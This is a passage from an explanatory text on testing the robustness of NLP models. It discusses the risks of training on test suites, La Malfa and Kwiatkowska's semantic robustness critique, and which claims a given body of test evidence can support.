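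Training a model on one test can also make it do worse on a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained only on the first kind of pair can learn that swapping the names always produces a duplicate, and then get the second kind wrong.

The mix of data in the second round of training matters. When the researchers used test cases alone, one reading-comprehension model still passed most of the suite, but the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of the models trained this way answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. They did this on ordinary questions as well as on the INVs, which a model passes if its answer never changes.

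Luz de Araujo and Roth don't recommend training on such tests with current methods. Their models are small and old by today's standards, and a general-purpose model might generalise better from the same examples. But the supplier can easily copy their design. If it trains its model on complaints with swapped street names, it should then test the model on edits it left out of training, such as swapped customer or company names, and on unedited complaints.

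### Is a small change the right thing to test?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object to the idea behind much of this testing. Researchers borrowed their usual notion of robustness from image recognition, where a model should give the same answer for every image within a small distance of the original. Written for text, the condition is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

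where x is the text as the model represents it, with each word turned into a list of numbers. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska see three problems with this:

- Most points near a word's numbers don't correspond to any word, so a guarantee about them has no meaning in language.
- Replacing words one at a time can turn "the movie was good" into "the film was nice" but not into "an enjoyable thriller".
- Words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", often lie close together, so the condition can require the model to treat them alike.

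They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as negating the opinion in a sentence, produces a set of new texts from an original. The rule may add or remove words and may change the label, provided that an ideal judge could still say what the right answer is. If p is the model's performance on the task, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect, and p′ is its performance on the new texts, the model is robust to that rule when

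average p′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small allowance. The model doesn't have to keep its answer. It has to go on being right.

A model can be robust to small changes in a text and still handle negation or mixed opinions badly. In one experiment, simple networks were trained on film reviews with a method that guarantees the same answer within a small distance of each text, then tested on template sentences with negation, mixed opinions and sarcasm. On mixed opinions, one type of network fell from 47% accuracy without the guarantee to 28% or 29% with it. Another type improved on negation, but only from 38% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. BERT, without the guarantee, reached 79% on negation, 70% on mixed opinions and 85% on sarcasm, although it was no more accurate than the simple networks on ordinary reviews.

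The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and the templates affect the result. Without the guarantee, the first type of network scored 40% on the researchers' own negation templates and 63% on negated sentences that other researchers had collected. These experiments show that a guarantee about small changes doesn't necessarily make a network able to handle negation, but the percentages themselves mean little.

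Their definition has a gap of its own, because it compares a model only with itself. A model that always answers "positive" performs no better than guessing on the original texts, so it can't do much worse on the new ones and counts as robust:

| Notion of robustness | Condition | Can a model that always gives one answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance to small changes | Same answer for every allowed edit | Yes |
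| Semantic robustness | Not much less accurate on the new texts | Yes, because it was already no better than guessing |
| Contrast consistency | Right on the original and on every edit | No, if any edit changes the label |

Testing semantic robustness also requires a correct answer for every new text, so it loses the main advantage of an invariance test (INV), which is that it works on unlabelled data.

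The older notion of robustness is still useful. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska themselves show that replacing words is a special case of a linguistic rule, so the disagreement is mostly about which rules to include. Morris and colleagues argue that the right restrictions on an edit depend on who might make it. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay has to keep it grammatical, while people sharing an illegal document don't mind if readers notice the changes. A company that faces such an opponent needs to know how small changes can affect its model. A model that changes its answer because of one harmless typing error also has a fault under any definition of robustness.

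CheckList's minimum functionality tests and directional expectation tests already cover negation, word order and changes of opinion, which is most of what La Malfa and Kwiatkowska ask for. The mistake they describe is running only the invariance tests and calling the result robustness.

### Claims and the evidence they need

The claims below go roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest:

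| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model can fail in this way." | One failure that a person has checked and that recurs when the tester runs it again |
| "This rule changes the answer on 5% of our complaints." | A random sample of complaints, the share that the rule could edit, an audit of the edits and a repeat run without edits |
| "The model uses the place name correctly." | An INV where the name shouldn't matter, and a test where a new name requires a new answer |
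| "Model A is more robust than model B." | The same edited items for both, and a lower failure rate on every rule or weights fixed in advance for a stated reason |
| "The repair worked." | Better results on tests left out of the training, with no loss on ordinary items or on edits that should change the answer |
| "Our customers' typing errors cause 2% of wrong answers." | Labelled complaints with real errors, compared with corrected versions of the same complaints |
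| "The model understands negation." | Several wordings, negations that change the label and others that don't, and real sentences as well as templates |
| "The model treats these groups equally." | Many templates and real texts, with error rates for each group; passing a few simple tests is not enough |
| "The model is robust." | No test suite can support this; the tester should name the edits, the texts and the failure rates instead |
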